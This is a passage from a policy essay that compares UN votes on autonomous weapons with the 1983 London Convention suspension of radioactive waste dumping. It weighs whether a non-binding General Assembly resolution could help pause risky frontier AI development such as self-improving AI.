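Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those that abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) says many of the states that opposed the text or abstained were investing heavily in such weapons. The United States neither opposed the text nor abstained that year, but in 2025 it voted against, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China abstained again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In the autumn of 2026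 the resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The majorities on autonomous weapons are far larger than any the opponents of dumping won before 1993. The 2025 resolution had the support of 93 per cent of the states that voted or abstained, compared with 63 per cent for the 1983 suspension of dumping. But some of the dumping states gradually joined the majority, beginning with the Netherlands, whereas the United States, a producer of autonomous weapons, moved into opposition.

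The votes have had little visible effect on the weapons themselves. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of them, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives a more cautious account, quoting activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. On either account, no major producer has announced that it will stop because of a resolution.

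The diplomatic effect is easier to see. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to negotiations. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had voted in 1983 to suspend dumping.

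The proposal failed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference chair presented this as a decision to start drafting an instrument. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark, however, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

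The voting rule made a difference because the weapons convention works by consensus, which let the producers block binding negotiations just by objecting. Nearly 100 countries had backed such negotiations. Under the London Convention's rule for annexes, 86 votes would have been enough at a meeting of all 128 parties to the weapons convention, so the supporters would probably have won if most of them were parties. The producers could then have opted out, but they would have had to do so publicly and explain why.

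Autonomous weapons are a better guide to AI than radioactive waste is, because the states that build them think they need them and fear rivals that have them. But the resolutions on autonomous weapons are an incomplete test, because they asked states to talk and prepare for negotiations, whereas the 1983 resolution asked governments to stop dumping. Nobody knows how the states producing these weapons would have responded to a direct call for a halt. Several of them are also at war or arming against a neighbour, which makes restraint harder for them than for a company deciding when to train its next model.

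A related vote shows that countries can favour human control in general but oppose a text about their own weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it. The vote suggests that states will agree more easily on Burnham's principle, "humans must always retain control over AI systems", than on any rule that applies it.

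### How a non-binding vote could matter

The best argument for a vote is that the 1983 resolution worked, even though it was not binding, because people inside the dumping countries used it. It gave British unions an international decision to cite and British ministers a review to wait for.

Similar groups could use a General Assembly resolution on AI. Members of Congress who want a ban could cite it, as could engineers who object to a project. The heads of AI companies might find it even more useful. Amodei and Altman both say they favour limits, and a developer that fears slowing down alone needs a common point at which everyone is supposed to stop. A call from 150 governments would provide that point and give companies a reason for stopping that they could present to investors.

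The wording of a resolution would matter a great deal, as governments could support the temporary halt Spain proposed in 1983 without deciding whether dumping was dangerous. A comparable resolution on AI would leave today's models alone and ask developers to suspend one activity, such as letting AI design its successors without human direction, until an independent panel had reported. Governments that want more AI for their hospitals and schools could vote for this because it would take nothing from them.

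States also find it easier to give up what they have not begun. The parties to the London Convention argued for a decade over dumping drums of radioactive waste, but as early as 1984 they agreed to hold off burying waste under the seabed, which several countries were studying but none had done. This favours an early vote, before companies have built their business around the activity. For AI that improves itself, not much time may be left, because developers already use their models for a growing share of their research.

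### Why it might change nothing

The same history can be used to argue that a vote alone would not limit frontier AI. The British ship stayed in port in 1983 because it had no crew, not because of the vote, and several other governments had already given in to people they depended on. Without a boycott or something like it, a resolution on AI would be a request to two powerful governments that see AI as a contest with each other. The 1983 resolution was also a request, and the Soviet Union went on dumping in secret for eight more years.

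A majority for limits on AI may never form. Almost every state that voted to suspend dumping had no interest in doing it, and by 1993 the former dumpers had little interest left. With AI, even countries without a developer use the models, hope to build their own, or sell parts to those who do. The United States could offer chips to governments that abstain, and China could offer open models and training, while nobody in the dumping dispute had anything as attractive to offer.

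The pace of AI development is a further problem. The suspension took ten years to become a ban, and the technology for dumping drums at sea did not improve in that time. The UN panel found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At the slower rate, ten years would bring 17 doublings, or a more than hundred-thousand-fold increase, if the trend lasted that long. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A review like IGPRAD's, which took seven years, would end long after the models it examined had become obsolete.

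The sceptical case is stronger for any limit that would require the United States or China to give up a lead over the other. The precedent is more encouraging for a narrow, temporary halt that both could verify and that the main companies had already said they wanted, because the sacrifice would be closer to the one the dumping states faced. A vote by the other states could then help turn an informal understanding between the leaders into a public commitment that either would find embarrassing to break.
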